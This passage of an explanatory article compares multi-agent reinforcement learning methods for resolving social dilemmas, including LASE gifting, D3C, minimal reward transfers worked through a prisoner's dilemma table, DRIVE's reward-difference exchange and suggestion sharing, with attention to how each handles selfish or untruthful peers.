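The inequity-averse agents did much worse than LASE in Cleanup, even though they had access to their peers' rewards. Agents trained on the group's total reward did better than LASE in the four-agent version, but shared the reward less equally (they scored 0.50 for equality against LASE's 0.80, where 1 is equal). In one LASE group of four, a single agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, and gifts from the other three made up part of the difference.

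The strongest argument for LASE is how it treats selfish peers. When Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent with three selfish learners in Cleanup, its gifts led one of them to clean. In the same position, an agent trained on the group's total reward did all the cleaning itself and got nothing. With partners that followed fixed rules, the LASE agent gave most to one that always cleaned and least to one that always went for apples. An ordinary SVO agent gives all its peers the same weight, however they behave.

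LASE doesn't need access to its peers' rewards or networks, but it must observe their actions. It estimates what they see, so it can misjudge what they were likely to do. The recipients must count the gifts as reward, and something must ensure that promised gifts arrive.

### Learned weights with access to every reward

Other methods learn how much agents should care about one another but still need access to the agents' rewards. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved social preferences instead of setting them by hand. According to Li and colleagues, a small neural network combines past and future rewards, and an evolutionary algorithm selects the network's weights. This can produce preferences that a single angle cannot describe. Kong and colleagues count the method among those that need direct access to others' rewards.

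D3C (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) learns a table of how agents share their losses. It adjusts the table to lower the price of anarchy, which measures how bad the worst equilibrium is. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note that D3C balances reducing the group's loss against keeping transfers small, so it may not reach the best outcome. They add that even a perfect price of anarchy doesn't guarantee coordination, because the players may still have to agree on one of several equally good outcomes.

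Li and colleagues found that D3C, like LToS, produced hardly any cleaning in two-agent Cleanup. More information about rewards evidently does not guarantee better weights.

### The smallest sufficient transfer

Willis and colleagues ask how little of their reward agents need to share to resolve a dilemma. They count a dilemma as resolved when cooperating is best for each player whatever the others do. Their measure only moves existing reward between players, unlike the selfishness level, which adds reward from an unspecified source.

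In their prisoner's dilemma, you get 3 points if the other player cooperates, plus 1 point if you defect. The table shows the payoffs, yours first, when both players agree to send each other a fixed share of their points.

| Outcome | No transfer | Each sends 25% | Each sends 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| You cooperate, other defects | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1.6, 2.4 |
| You defect, other cooperates | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 2.4, 1.6 |
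| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the players give each other 25% of their rewards, each earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whichever action they choose. A larger share makes cooperation strictly better. Each player can therefore keep at most three quarters, which corresponds to an angle of 18.4°. Both players have good reason to sign the agreement because it raises their payoffs from 1 to 3. Once both cooperate, the payments cancel out.

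In larger groups, players can keep much more of their rewards and still have reason to cooperate if they choose whom to share with. Suppose the players form a ring and cooperating gives 3 points to the next player only. If everyone shares equally with all the others, three players can keep at most 60% of their rewards and ten players only 25%. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 75% in a ring of any size. Neither SVO formula can take advantage of this, because both average over all peers. Choosing whom to share with doesn't help when every player's cooperation benefits all the others equally.

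The agreement doesn't suit every game. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate can defect and earn 4, but would get only 3 after signing. Even a transfer that produces the best total may divide that total in a way one player considers unfair. The general calculation also checks every combination of actions, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra player.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* extends the equal-sharing version to games in the Melting Pot collection. Agents trained with the estimated amount of sharing settled on outcomes that were good for the group. Some of the games turned out not to be dilemmas by this measure.

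Willis and colleagues assume that the agreement is binding and that a point is worth the same to every player. To make it binding, they suggest legal contracts, automatic payments by software, or programs that inspect one another before playing. But a contract to send 25% of a reward is hard to enforce without knowing the total. A player who earns 4 points and declares 2 sends half a point instead of one, and the recipient can't tell. Somebody has to verify the total, so players may still have to disclose their rewards, to an auditor instead of to each other. Verification is easier when the reward is money that passes through a bank than when it is a number inside an agent's training program.

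### Exchanging something other than reward

Shares have the advantage of growing and shrinking with the rewards. Payments of a fixed size don't, so they can stop working if all the rewards in a game change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose a method called DRIVE, in which agents exchange reward *differences*:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its current reward to its neighbours.
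2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that number.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. A neighbour that received such messages subtracts the lowest reply it gave.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector that earns 4 reports it to a partner that has been earning 0. The partner replies with −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the partner with 4. Defecting on a cooperator now gives the worst payoff in the game.

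Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE over 20 runs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins and Harvest, while rewards rose, decayed or fluctuated during training. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. With a fixed-payment method, cooperation fell substantially in nearly every test. The reward changes affected all agents equally, so the results don't show that DRIVE can handle agents that measure reward in different units.

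Agents using DRIVE reveal their individual rewards to neighbours and rely on truthful replies. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply can impose an unjustified penalty. Because the formula uses only the lowest reply, one dishonest neighbour may be enough to cause this.

Agents can also suggest actions to their peers. In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (2024), each agent keeps its own reward and learns both its own policy and suggestions for its peers. It sends each peer only the suggested probabilities for that peer's actions. In Cleanup, for example, an apple picker might suggest that a peer near the river clean with 90% probability.

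Suggestions don't depend on a common unit of reward, and no agent has to give up any of its own reward. They reveal something about what the sender wants, much as its own choices would. The recipient must be willing to give them some weight, even though a selfish sender would gain by suggesting that everyone else clean. This is less of a concern because the method is designed for agents that are meant to cooperate.

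A designer could also ignore the agents' own rewards and train a reward model on outside judgements of how well the whole group did. The agents would then not need to share their rewards with one another, but the judges would have to see enough of the outcome to assess it, and the agents' owners would have to accept the judges' idea of a good outcome.
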